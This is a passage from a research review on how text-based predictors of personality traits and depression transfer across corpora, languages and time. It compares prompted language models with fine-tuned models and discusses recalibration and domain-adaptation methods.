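Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in Black people's language, or may show in markers they did not examine, such as tone of voice. De Freitas (2024), in *Do "Black individuals" really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, thinks the setting is a better explanation. Facebook posts are public, and people who face prejudice may reveal signs of mental illness only in private conversations. If so, text messages from the same participants should show the markers, but nobody appears to have run that test. He also points out that BERT, which Rai's team used for a second set of models, was trained only on books and Wikipedia, and that newer models might handle the posts better. A newer model might detect other cues, but it would not change the result for "I", which comes from counting words.

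Overfitting therefore cannot be the whole explanation for this cue. There is less evidence about personality traits, because few researchers have tested whether the link between a single cue and a Big Five trait changes between settings.

### From questionnaire answers to diaries and speech

De Duro, Franchino and Stella (2026), in *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics*, tested several prediction models across genres, using text written by language models. They gave the language models invented personas, each with an age, an income, a mental health status and a level of each Big Five trait. The language models completed questionnaires in Italian in character and explained every answer. The researchers then trained random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate the questionnaire scores from the personas' details and two kinds of text feature. Emotion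 features measured how strongly a text expressed emotions such as sadness and fear, and network features described how its words were linked by grammar and meaning.

The team next had one of the language models, Mistral Small, write diary entries for personas with very low or very high scores on a questionnaire called the DASS-21, and applied the random forests to the entries without retraining them. In one version of the test, the diary prompt specified a total score for the questionnaire, and in the other, a score for one of its three parts. The table shows how well the random forests did on each part. The AUCs are converted from the effect sizes in the paper.

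| Score | R² on questionnaire explanations | AUC on diaries, total score specified | AUC on diaries, one part specified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Stress | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Anxiety | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The models' order of accuracy reversed between the questionnaire explanations and the diaries. The anxiety model went from most accurate to least, so in-domain accuracy was a poor guide to how well a model would transfer. De Duro and colleagues attribute this to the features each model used. The depression model drew mainly on emotions, which a diary can express in much the same way as an explanation, while the anxiety model relied more on network features.

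The paper also states that several network features reversed sign between genres, so a feature that went with higher scores in one genre went with lower scores in the other. This would be the most damaging form of concept shift, but the paper does not name the features or give figures. Text length is a possible cause, because longer texts produce networks with more words and links, and the prompts limited the diaries to a set number of words. If anxious personas wrote longer explanations, the anxiety model may have learned to use length as a shortcut, which would support the corpus view instead.

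The team also applied the depression models, using only the text features, to transcribed speech from 115 Italians, 63 of whom had a clinical diagnosis of depression. The better model had an AUC of 0.78 and classified 68% of the speakers correctly, compared with 55% for labeling everyone depressed. Some cues therefore worked in speech as well as in written explanations, and for people as well as for language models, which would be surprising if every setting had its own way of expressing depression. The scores themselves were unusable, with medians of 21 for the controls and 32 for the patients on a scale that ends at about 20.

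The diary results depend heavily on which language model wrote the diaries. The team first tried Qwen, then switched to Mistral Small when most of the tests failed. With Qwen, the depression model's best AUC was only 0.67, reached when the prompt made the diaries resemble questionnaire explanations. Since language models wrote both the explanations and the diaries, the differences between anxiety and depression may reflect how Mistral Small portrays these conditions rather than how people with them write.

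### What a task lets people show

A trait can also stay hidden when the setting gives people no occasion to express it. Yang and Li (2026), in *From direct scoring to cue integration*, use the lens model to argue that the task is part of the measurement. They also draw on trait activation theory, which holds that different situations make different traits easy to express. For example, people asked to describe a party have more opportunity to reveal extraversion than people asked to describe a spreadsheet.

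The study's 374 participants, mostly young working adults at training sessions in China, filled in a Big Five questionnaire. About a day later, they looked at a picture of numbered characters and answered five questions aloud. For three of the questions, they said which character was most like them at work, with family and with friends. For the other two, they said which characters they liked most and least. A language model classified 82% to 91% of answers to the first three questions as directly about the speaker, compared with under 4% for the other two. Someone who praises a hard-working character may be describing an ideal rather than themselves.

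Yang and Li compared several ways of turning the transcripts into scores. For the last two rows of the table, a language model extracted evidence for each trait, and a model trained on questionnaire scores then weighted that evidence.

| Method | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Neuroticism | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word categories | 0.09 | −0.06 | 0.11 | 0.06 | −0.08 |
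| Text vectors | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5.4, direct scores | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek 3.2, direct scores | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5.4, extracted evidence | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek 3.2, extracted evidence | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The four methods in which GPT-5.4 or DeepSeek 3.2 judged the answers all reached correlations of about 0.45 for extraversion, but none exceeded 0.16 for openness. Yang and Li attribute this difference to the task. Placing oneself in a social scene invites people to talk about how sociable they are, but choosing a character from a fixed picture gives them little reason to mention art, ideas or imagination. They also suspect that people at a workplace event avoided talking about distress, which would hide neuroticism. The results also depended on the method, with correlations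 for conscientiousness ranging from 0.04 to 0.29.

One study with one task cannot show that a different task would have given a different result. Extraversion was also the easiest trait to predict on PANDORA, so it might be easier to detect than openness anywhere. Some results on student essays count against this. *Cross-Lingual Attention Distillation with Personality-Informed Generative Augmentation for Multilingual Personality Recognition* (2026) reports results for six models on Essays, and all six had their highest balanced accuracy on openness, whereas extraversion was far ahead in the picture task. The strongest of the five standard models reached 62% for openness and 56% for extraversion, equivalent to correlations of about 0.37 and 0.18 if the classes are equal in size. However, none of the six models had its highest F1 score on openness, so the evidence from Essays is mixed.

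The essay task gives imaginative people plenty of freedom. But the students also differed from the Chinese participants in age, language and culture, so the task may not explain the change. Researchers could find out by giving the same people both tasks. If Yang and Li are right, better training data would do little to improve predictions of openness from the picture task, because people's answers contain too little evidence of it. Yakut Kılıç and Pan overlook this kind of failure, which can occur because the evidence for a trait varies with what someone writes while their questionnaire score stays the same.

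### Other languages and later years

Cues can also change when a predictor is moved to another language, because the grammar differs. *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* found no link between "I" and the severity of depression, possibly because Korean speakers often leave out "I" when the subject is clear. The paper's other explanation is that all the participants were patients with bipolar disorder. *Detecting depression of Chinese microblog users via text analysis* likewise found that "I" contributed little on Weibo, a Chinese social network, where depressed users often omit the subject. It adds that Chinese writers sometimes use first-person pronouns to create closeness with the reader. However, Wang and colleagues found more use of "I" among Chinese students with symptoms when they recalled negative memories, so grammar cannot be the whole explanation.

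Methods for transferring personality predictors between languages usually start from word vectors that place translations close together. A model trained on English can then process Spanish, but this relies on the assumption that a Spanish word is evidence of the same trait as its English translation. The assumption may hold better for some traits than for others, since Siddique and Fung's 2017 predictor, which used such vectors, had an advantage on only three of the five traits. *GlobalTrait*, a 2018 method, also aligns the vectors by personality, which would be unnecessary if translations always carried the same information about traits.

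Language also changes over time, but there is little direct evidence on how quickly personality predictors become outdated. *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models* (Ushio and Camacho-Collados, 2024) tested language models on five Twitter tasks. Models trained on older tweets did worse at recognising names and detecting hate speech, but not significantly worse at classifying topics or sentiment. If personality predictors behave similarly, those that rely on emotion words should stay accurate longer than those that rely on names of bands, games or politicians.

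*No Time Like the Present* (2022) found that models that moderate readers' comments became less accurate as the gap between training and test periods grew. The fall was much larger when a model trained on older comments was tested on newer ones than the other way round. If the same words had come to mean different things, accuracy should have suffered in both directions. The asymmetry suggests that the main problem was new vocabulary, much of it from the COVID-19 pandemic, which is closer to covariate shift than to concept shift.

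People's circumstances change faster than their traits, which creates a further difficulty for personality predictors. Self-reported Big Five scores from several years apart correlate at about 0.6 or more. Novikov and colleagues conclude from the few available studies that predicted traits are less stable than self-reported ones. Someone who changes jobs or has a child will write about different things, and this may change their predicted traits even if their personality stays the same.

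## Whether prompted language models avoid the loss

A prompted language model is not fitted to writers with known trait scores, so it cannot learn from one class of students that "sorority" goes with extraversion. In principle, every collection of texts is new to it, so there is no in-domain accuracy to compare with its accuracy on new kinds of text. The relevant measures are how well its zero-shot predictions match people's questionnaire scores and how much this varies between kinds of text.

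### Why prompting might help or fail

*Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* describes earlier predictors as limited by their need for training data and predefined features. Prompting requires neither, so it skips the training step in which a model can pick up shortcut cues.

A prompted model still has to link words to traits, and it learns those links from its general training text. This text includes psychology papers, but also novels, advice columns and other writing about shy or tidy people. In lens-model terms, the model may weight cues partly by popular ideas about them rather than by their measured validity. If it relies on a popular idea that is wrong, it will make the same mistake on every corpus, so comparing corpora won't reveal the mistake.

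The model may also have seen some of the test texts during training, perhaps with their labels, since the Essays corpus and the small myPersonality sample have been in circulation for years. Harbison and Goel (2026) point out in *LEX-EC* that outsiders cannot tell whether this happened with a commercial model, so results on public corpora are not a fully clean test.

Prompting also does not solve two older problems. A model still cannot infer a trait that the text does not reveal. Without labels, it also has no information about how scores are distributed in the group, so it has to guess what counts as a 4 out of 5.

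### Facebook posts, streams of thought and diaries

The best-known early success is *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (Peters and Matz, 2024). They gave Facebook status updates to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI models now several generations old, and asked for Big Five scores. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026) reports that these scores correlated with self-reports at 0.29 to 0.33, and that GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5. Predictors trained and tested on PANDORA reach correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, so the prompted models did about as well without any labelled examples.

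In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that language models' scores agreed with self-reports as well as or better than several established benchmarks, including ratings by other people and purpose-built machine learning models. They used seven commercial models, including versions of ChatGPT and Claude, to score spontaneous streams of thought and daily video diaries from two groups of people. The scores also predicted daily behaviour and mental health outcomes. According to the University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind*, older methods of text analysis did not perform nearly as well.

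Results differed between the seven models, and their average agreed with self-reports best. Some simple algebra shows why averaging helps. If m models each correlate at r with the questionnaire and at c with each other, and their scores have the same spread, the average correlates with the questionnaire at

r√m / √(1 + (m − 1)c)

With seven models, r = 0.30 and c = 0.60, this gives 0.37. Averaging cancels the errors that differ between models but not the ones they share, so the gain disappears as c approaches 1.

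*Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* reports an average correlation of 0.42 between zero-shot scores and self-reports of mental health symptoms, close to the 0.43 to 0.45 for ratings by people who know the person. Scores for each type of symptom also matched the corresponding self-report better than they matched the others, so they measured more than general distress. However, symptoms are not traits, and someone who is struggling may well talk about it in a diary.

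### Interviews about difficult experiences

The results were much weaker in Zhu, Li and colleagues' *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations* (2025). Interviewers had recorded 555 American adults talking about their daily activities, a difficult experience, how they handle emotions, and one negative and one positive event. The team analysed 518 people with complete scores on the BFI-10, a questionnaire with only two items per trait. They prompted GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-5 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

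The highest correlation, 0.27, was for a single questionnaire item, "tends to be lazy". The highest for a whole trait was GPT-4.1 Mini's 0.25 for conscientiousness. For the item "is outgoing, sociable", all the models' correlations were negative. The models also gave too many high scores. For agreeableness and conscientiousness, they placed up to 300 more people in the top category than the questionnaire did.

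When the team ran GPT-4.1 Mini three times on the same 50 transcripts, its trait scores agreed at 0.81 to 1.00, where 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4.1 Mini, Llama and DeepSeek agreed with each other at 0.54 to 0.76. The models therefore scored people similarly, but their scores bore little relation to how the people described themselves. Human strangers' judgments of a person show the same pattern.

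For example, one participant described in an interview a week full of recruitment events, group activities and time with friends. A model gave an extraversion score of 4.5, but the participant's own score was 2.0. Zhu, Li and colleagues suggest that the models mistake a passing situation for a lasting trait. Prompting the models to reason step by step did not help consistently, and it reduced agreement among the models to 0.11–0.34.

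The amount of text mattered too. With only the first 100 words, most trait correlations were below 0.06. With 1,000 words, they rose to 0.22 for agreeableness and 0.21 for conscientiousness. Using the full transcripts, which averaged about 3,000 words, brought no further improvement. It is unclear which model produced these figures, because the published paper names GPT-4.1 Mini while an earlier version, Zhu, Jin and Coifman's *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (2025), names GPT-4o Mini.

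The team may have harmed the results by removing punctuation and common words from the transcripts. They used a standard word list from the NLTK software library that includes "I", "my" and "not", so "I was not happy" becomes "happy". A prompted model works best on ordinary sentences, and pronouns and negations are among the cues that personality researchers have studied most. The two-item trait scores are also noisier than scores from longer questionnaires. The study is therefore good evidence that prompting can fail, but the same models would probably do better with intact transcripts.

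### Prompting and fine-tuning on the same interviews

If prompting failed because the models had no labelled examples, training on the interviews should have helped a lot. Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) tested this on the same 518 people in *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa and Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA, which keeps a model's original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. For a table of 768 by 768 weights, the smallest correction they used (rank 8) has 12,288 adjustable numbers instead of 589,824. Having fewer numbers to adjust makes overfitting less likely when labels are scarce. They also fitted regressions to text vectors from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small.

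The table shows correlations with self-reports. The ranges cover three sizes of correction.

| Trait | GPT-4.1 Mini, prompted | RoBERTa, fine-tuned | Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | Regression on OpenAI vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.04 | 0.14 to 0.20 | −0.13 to −0.03 | 0.09 |
| Agreeableness | 0.13 | 0.05 to 0.17 | −0.07 to 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.25 | −0.10 to 0.22 | −0.05 to 0.16 | 0.07 |
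| Neuroticism | 0.07 | 0.20 to 0.24 | 0.03 to 0.11 | −0.05 |
| Openness | 0.02 | 0.20 to 0.26 | −0.10 to 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.10 | 0.15 to 0.19 | −0.01 to 0.03 | 0.06 |

RoBERTa had the best average, but the differences between models are uncertain because the test set was only 20% of the data, about 104 people. At that size, a correlation of 0.20 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.38. RoBERTa's result for conscientiousness fell from 0.22 to −0.10 as the correction grew, which also suggests a lot of noise.

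Even the best fine-tuned model had low in-domain accuracy, so a lack of labelled examples does not fully explain the weak result from prompting. Either these transcripts contain little evidence of personality, or about 400 training examples are too few to find it. Fine-tuning has a clearer advantage when people answer questions designed to assess personality and the sample is large. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* found that agreement with self-reports rose as researchers customised the model more, and zero-shot scoring performed worst.

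### Essays, myPersonality and PANDORA

Di Cursi and colleagues gave the same either-or task to GPT-4 and four small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 7B and Phi-3) on three corpora, which shows how much results depend on the texts and labels. They ran 135 experiments, using two kinds of prompt for the open models and one for GPT-4. The model reached an F1 score of at least 0.5 on both the "present" and the "absent" class in only 13 of them.

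The table shows six of GPT-4's better results. The last column is the balanced accuracy, the average of the two recalls. Guessing would score 50%.

| Corpus and trait | Share labelled "present" | Accuracy | Recall, "absent" | Recall, "present" | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays, agreeableness | 53% | 59% | 52% | 66% | 59% |
| Essays, extraversion | 52% | 57% | 40% | 73% | 56.5% |
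| Essays, openness | 51% | 54% | 26% | 79% | 52.5% |
| myPersonality, openness | 70% | 63% | 24% | 79% | 51.5% |
| myPersonality, agreeableness | 53% | 54% | 36% | 70% | 53% |
| PANDORA, openness | 45% | 51% | 46% | 57% | 51.5% |

GPT-4's highest accuracy in the table is 63%, for openness on myPersonality, but this is one of its worst results. Always answering "present" would have scored 70%. GPT-4 recognised only 24% of the people labelled low in openness, so its answers barely distinguished them from the people labelled open.

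The bias towards "present" appears in every row, and the instructions probably contributed to it. Di Cursi and colleagues told GPT-4 to answer 1 for "high or moderate" levels of a trait and 0 for low levels. The labels in Essays split the students into two nearly equal halves, so a model that followed this instruction perfectly would have labelled too many students high. The short prompt for the open models had no such wording, but some of them had an even stronger bias. Llama 3.1 8B marked neuroticism as present in about 94% of the essays.

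A longer prompt with trait descriptions and lists of adjectives usually made the bias toward "present" worse, raising recall for "present" and lowering it for "absent". The general template lists detailed characteristics only for the answer 1, which may have pushed the models toward that answer. The longer prompt helped when a model had started with the opposite bias. With it, Mistral reached 62% recall for "absent" and 60% for "present" on agreeableness in myPersonality, the most balanced of the 135 results.

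Other studies have found that models tend to give flattering scores. In one by Derner and colleagues (2024), as described by Di Cursi and colleagues, GPT-4 rated short texts by 155 Czech participants and often answered "high" but rarely "low". In another, by Ganesan and colleagues (2023), GPT-3 tended to predict high openness and low neuroticism. Llama's neuroticism results are hard to explain as flattery and look more like a tendency to answer yes when asked whether something is present.

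Of the 13 experiments that passed the F1 test, seven used Essays, five used myPersonality and one used PANDORA. The test is much harder to pass when one class is small, as it is for most traits in PANDORA, so the single pass does not show that PANDORA's writers reveal less. For example, if 20% of people are in the high class and a predictor with a respectable correlation of 0.4 labels 20% as high, its F1 for that class is only about 0.38. The one PANDORA experiment that passed was for openness, the trait with the most even split.

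The texts differ as well. The team merged each myPersonality user's status updates into one text, with a median length of 318 words, but scored PANDORA's much shorter comments one at a time. On PANDORA, a model therefore had to judge someone's lasting personality from a single comment, which might be about a video game. Merging each user's comments would have been a fairer test of whether prompting works on Reddit.

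### Questions that match the questionnaire

Some much higher published figures come from studies where people answered questions about what the model was supposed to predict. Li, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated*, call this a mirror evaluation because the text mirrors the measurement. It is a form of criterion contamination, which occurs when the score to be predicted comes partly from the same information that the model receives.

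The team interviewed 110 people at a university twice in one session. The first interview covered their life history, including education, relationships, health and plans. The second asked ten yes-or-no questions about symptoms of depression over the past two weeks, and each person's depression score was the number of symptoms present. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B then estimated this score from one transcript or the other. The team also compared the models' estimates with participants' answers to the PHQ-9, a separate depression questionnaire they had already filled in.

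| Model | Symptom interview, predicting the interview score | Life history, predicting the interview score | Symptom interview, predicting PHQ-9 | Life history, predicting PHQ-9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

The correlation of 0.90 mostly shows that a language model can count the symptoms someone has just confirmed. The symptom interview did not clearly predict PHQ-9 scores better than the life history did. This is unsurprising, because the interview score itself correlated with the PHQ-9 at only 0.58. A model whose output correlated with the interview score at 0.90, with errors unrelated to the PHQ-9, would correlate with the PHQ-9 at about 0.90 × 0.58 = 0.52.

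The life history interview also had some overlap, because it included questions about sleep, eating and mental health. When the team left out the sleep symptom, the correlation fell by only about 0.04, so overlap on sleep alone does not explain the result.

The same issue affects personality research, usually in a milder form. Matšenas and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash hold 20 short conversations with each of 33 people, using four questions designed for each trait. One asked whether the person would rather be alone or call a friend after an exhausting day. Correlations between the model's scores and a 50-item questionnaire ranged from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion. The questionnaire was separate from the conversations, so the model did not read off its answers, but the question about calling a friend is close to an extraversion item. The sample was also small,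 and the 95% confidence interval for the extraversion correlation runs from 0.29 to 0.77.

A larger experiment with GPT-4 suggests that accuracy depends on the purpose of the conversation. In a 2024 study by Peters, Cerf and Matz, summarised by Di Cursi and colleagues, 600 Americans chatted with the model under different conditions. Average correlations with self-reports reached about 0.45 when the chatbot was trying to assess personality, and were lowest when it acted as an ordinary assistant. High accuracy in an interview designed to assess personality is therefore a poor guide to how the same model will perform on emails or posts that people wrote for other reasons.

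### Newer models and masked words

Harbison and Goel published the broadest recent test in July 2026. They compared four OpenAI models (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, o3-mini and GPT-5.4-mini) and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 on three kinds of text: essays averaging 672 words, forum introductions by 226 graduate students averaging 89 words, and single Facebook statuses by 164 people averaging 17 words. The models labelled each writer high or low on every trait.

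On the full Essays corpus, GPT-5.4-mini's labels correlated with the students' at 0.22 for conscientiousness, 0.19 for extraversion, 0.17 for openness, 0.15 for agreeableness and 0.12 for neuroticism. Correlations between binary labels are lower than correlations between full scores. If both sets of labels split evenly, these figures correspond to full-score correlations of about 0.18 to 0.34, averaging 0.26. Di Cursi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Piastra and Catellani in which GPT-4's best correlations on Essays were 0.25 to 0.29. The conversion is rough, but there is no sign here that a small model from 2026 does better on this corpus than GPT-4 did.

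The models could predict almost nothing from the single statuses. Across five models, two prompts and five traits, four of 50 correlations were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce two or three. From the introductions, the models predicted only extraversion with any consistency, in seven of ten combinations of model and prompt. The introductions were private, so no model could have been trained on them. But they were also much shorter than the essays, so the difference in results does not show that the models had memorised Essays.

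Harbison and Goel then tested which words the predictions depended on. They kept function words, emotion words and words about thinking, and replaced nearly everything else with underscores. For GPT-4o mini on the introductions, the correlation for extraversion fell from 0.23 to 0.06. For GPT-5.4-mini on Essays, the correlation for conscientiousness fell from 0.22 to 0.12, while those for agreeableness and openness hardly changed. Predictions of extraversion and conscientiousness therefore seem to rely on what people write about, as they did in models trained on Essays. Masking also leaves less text and makes it look strange, which could explain part of the drop.

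GPT-4o mini may have relied on a stereotype that sporty people are extraverted. With the basic prompt, its explanations mentioned sports or fitness for 14 correct "high" extraversion labels and 14 incorrect ones, so the "high" labels explained this way were right only half the time. This evidence is suggestive at most, because a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer.

Harbison and Goel found that no model had a stable advantage and that the kind of text mattered more than the choice of model. Full-sized GPT-5.4 was similarly uneven in Yang and Li's picture task, where its direct scores were good only for extraversion. No published study appears to have tested the leading models of late 2026 on this task. Those models may infer more from long texts than the mostly small or older models in these studies, but probably not from a 17-word status update.

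## How much of the loss can be repaired

If researchers know the true scores of some people in a new corpus, they can use a simple formula to correct the average and spread of a predictor's scores. To correct how it ranks people, they need a better model or enough labels from the new corpus to train one.

### Correcting the average and spread

Recalibration replaces each predicted score with a point on a straight line:

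corrected score = true average + c × (predicted score − average prediction)

The best slope, c, is the correlation r multiplied by the standard deviation of the true scores and divided by that of the predictions. The fitted line removes the gap between the averages and gives the predictions the best spread, so R² rises to r², the most that any straight line can achieve. If c is positive, people stay in the same order and r does not change.

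For the invented extraversion predictor that opens the discussion of measurement, suppose true scores in the new corpus average 3.20 with a standard deviation of 0.70, and predictions average 3.55 with a standard deviation of 0.28. If the correlation between predicted and true scores is r = 0.20, the best slope for correcting the predictions is 0.20 × 0.70 / 0.28 = 0.5. Someone with a predicted score of 3.95, which is 0.40 above the average prediction, gets a corrected score of 3.20 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 3.40.

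| Version of the predictions | r | Spread relative to true scores | Gap in averages (standard deviations) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training corpus | 0.40 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 |
| New corpus, uncorrected | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| New corpus, average corrected | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.00 |
| New corpus, average and spread corrected | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| New corpus, spread matched to true scores | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0 | −0.60 |

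R² fell by 0.41 on the new corpus. Recalibration recovers 0.29 of that, and the other 0.12 is lost because the predictor ranks people less accurately. The recalibrated scores are no longer misleading, but they are hardly useful, since their mean absolute error is about 0.55 scale points, compared with 0.56 for giving everyone the average score.

Researchers also have to estimate the line from labelled people. With 50 people, errors in the estimated line would on average cancel the whole gain in this example. With 200, R² would be about 0.03. A small sample can also produce a negative slope by chance, which would reverse the ranking of people's predicted scores.

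Recalibration works well for label shift, where the new group has a different average or spread on the trait, and when the new texts raise or lower every prediction by a similar amount. It cannot help if the cues are no longer related to the trait.

### Rescaling without any labels

Most users have no questionnaire scores from the new corpus. Yakut Kılıç and Pan designed their 2016 correction for this situation. It treats the predictor as a black box, so a customer of a commercial service could apply it without seeing the model or its training data. It works as follows:

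1. Collect the predicted scores of many people in the new corpus, apply a power transformation (Box-Cox) that brings them closer to a bell curve, and estimate their average and standard deviation.
2. Do the same for a reference set of real questionnaire scores. Theirs came from more than 20,000 Facebook users, online workers and members of the general public.
3. Subtract the new corpus's average from each predicted score, divide by its standard deviation, multiply by the reference standard deviation and add the reference average.
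4. If someone has texts from several sources, such as Twitter and Quora, combine the corrected scores in a weighted average. The weights depend on the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of predicted and reference scores.

The weights are meant to favour sources whose predictions are close to the reference scores. The printed formula would do the opposite, because it multiplies each score by a number that grows with the gap between the two. The actual calculation presumably gave more weight to sources with smaller gaps.

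Yakut Kılıç and Pan report that the correction reduced mean squared error by 23% to 30%, depending on the dataset. They also found that the corrected distributions looked much more like the reference distribution, but step 3 makes this almost inevitable.

The method reduces error, but it gives the predictions the same spread as questionnaire scores, which is far too wide for a weak predictor. In the last row of the table, where r = 0.20, matching the spread lowers R² from −0.25 to −0.60, even with a correct average. With one source of text, the rescaled scores have a smaller squared error than giving everyone the reference average only if r is above 0.5, which few trait predictors reach even in-domain. A predictor with r = 0.3 could have 25% less error after the correction and still have 40% more error than a constant guess. Averaging several sources narrows the spread and reduces this problem.

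A simple change would be to multiply the reference standard deviation in step 3 by the correlation that earlier cross-corpus tests suggest, say 0.2. If the average is right, the predictions will then be no worse than a constant guess unless the true correlation is less than half the assumed one, or 0.1 in this case.

The assumption about the average is harder to fix. The method treats any difference between the new group's average and the reference average as an error. PANDORA's users really are more introverted than most people, and rescaling their predictions to the reference average would erase this difference. A researcher who compared occupations and rescaled each one separately would find that they all had the same average personality.

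### Correcting the inputs

A follow-up, *Automated Domain Bias Correction and Its Application in Text-Based Personality Analysis*, compares correcting a model's output with correcting its input features. It reports that correcting outputs reduced error by 20–30% in relative terms and that correcting features increased F1 by 48%.

A common correction is to standardise each feature within each corpus. Suppose "I" makes up an average of 6% of users' words on Facebook, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and 3% on Quora, with a standard deviation of 1. A Quora user at 4% is one standard deviation above the Quora average, so a model trained on Facebook would receive 8%, which is one standard deviation above the Facebook average. This method requires unlabelled texts from the new corpus, the average and standard deviation of each feature in the training corpus, and access to the model's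 inputs, which rules out most commercial services.

Adjusting each feature separately can change how people's predicted scores rank, and so improve r. This suits covariate shift, when one site's format or audience changes how often everyone uses certain words. It fails if a word indicates the opposite trait level on the new site. It also removes real differences if, for example, people on one site use "I" more because they are more neurotic.

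The increase in F1 does not show that the ranking improved. If two classes are equally large and a predictor puts everyone in the same one, its macro-F1 is 0.33. If r is 0.2, moving the cut-off to the middle of the predictor's scores would raise this to 0.56, an increase of about 70%, without changing anyone's rank.

### Using some labels from the new corpus

With labels from the new corpus, researchers can change the weights of individual cues. Guntuku and colleagues tried this when they moved their stress models from Facebook to Twitter. One method, Easy Adapt, makes three copies of every feature: one for all texts, one for Facebook only and one for Twitter only. The weight of a word on Twitter is the sum of its shared weight and its Twitter weight. A penalty on large weights keeps the platform-specific weights small unless the labelled data support larger ones. Easy Adapt is one of the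 few repairs that can deal with concept shift, because it allows a cue to have a positive weight on one platform and a negative weight on the other.

The researchers also tried Transfer Component Analysis, which needs no Twitter labels. It trains the model on combinations of features whose distributions are similar on both platforms. This reduces covariate shift, but a feature with similar distributions may still relate to stress differently on each platform.

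Adaptation improved on the unadapted models by 16%. The same gain would raise the Facebook word-category model's correlation on Twitter from 0.23 to about 0.27. This is worthwhile but small, partly because models trained directly on tweets had done no better than the unadapted ones, so there was little loss to repair.

*Personality Analysis from Online Short Video Platforms with Multi-domain Adaptation* (2024) proposes a method for cases with only a few labelled examples from the new platform. The method trains a model on several other platforms, then adapts it to the new one using a measure of how similar the platforms are. This should help most when one of the training platforms resembles the new one. However, that resemblance is hard to judge from a few labels when the trait explains so little of what people say.

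### Training on several corpora

Users without labels from the new corpus can still train on several other corpora, which should weaken shortcut cues. If a word correlates with extraversion at 0.3 in one corpus and not at all in another of the same size, training on both gives the word about half the weight it would get from the first alone. A word that correlates at 0.3 in both keeps its full weight. The method handles concept shift poorly, because a cue that correlates at 0.3 in one corpus and −0.3 in the other gets a weight near zero and no longer helps prediction in either.

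Mixing corpora also creates a new shortcut if their average scores differ. Thinking types make up 65% of PANDORA's MBTI users but 46% of the people in the Kaggle set, so a model trained on both can gain accuracy by recognising Reddit comments.

The most striking results for mixed training come from ProtoMBTI, a system that Li, Li and colleagues (2025) tested on these two corpora in *Cognitive Alignment in Personality Reasoning*. They first had a language model write extra posts in the style of the rarer types until all 16 types were about equally common. Recognising the forum then no longer helped predict the type, but most of the training texts were now synthetic. Next, they fine-tuned a small language model to turn texts into vectors and stored the vectors with their types. For a new text, the system retrieves the most similar stored examples, and a larger language model compares them with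 the text and chooses a type.

The table gives the average accuracy over the four MBTI pairs for different training and validation data. The validation data is used to choose between versions of the model.

| Training data | Validation data | Tested on Kaggle | Tested on PANDORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same corpus as the test | Same corpus as the test | 85.1% | 71.4% |
| Both corpora | Same corpus as the test | 93.5% | 96.4% |
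| Both corpora | The other corpus | 91.6% | 90.9% |

Li and colleagues describe the last row as a cross-dataset evaluation, but they changed only the validation data. Both corpora were still in the training set, so neither was new to the model. Their introduction also gives 96.4% as the result "under distribution shift", although both the training and validation data for that figure came from PANDORA. The experiment shows how the model performs when labelled data from the target corpus is available, but not how it would perform on a corpus it has never seen.

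There are also reasons to doubt the figures. An accuracy of 96% is implausible because people's own answers change when they retake a questionnaire. The PANDORA test set supposedly had the same mix of types as the corpus, but according to the published counts it was 57% introverts, compared with 79% in the corpus. A random tenth of the corpus would almost never differ that much. The main text describes the mixed condition as a combination of datasets, but an appendix describes it as a combination of several language models.

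The procedure also used the test labels. After each prediction, the system checked it against the person's true type and, if it was right, stored the text as an example for later predictions. Someone applying the system to unlabelled texts could not do this.

Mixed training can also make predictions worse, as it did when Tan and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on Essays and the Kaggle set together. A useful test would be to train on two of the corpora and keep all texts from the third, labelled or not, out of training and validation.

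### Allowing a model to use only symptoms

Another approach is to limit what a model can learn. *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires* did this using the nine symptoms in the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire, which include low mood, fatigue and poor sleep.

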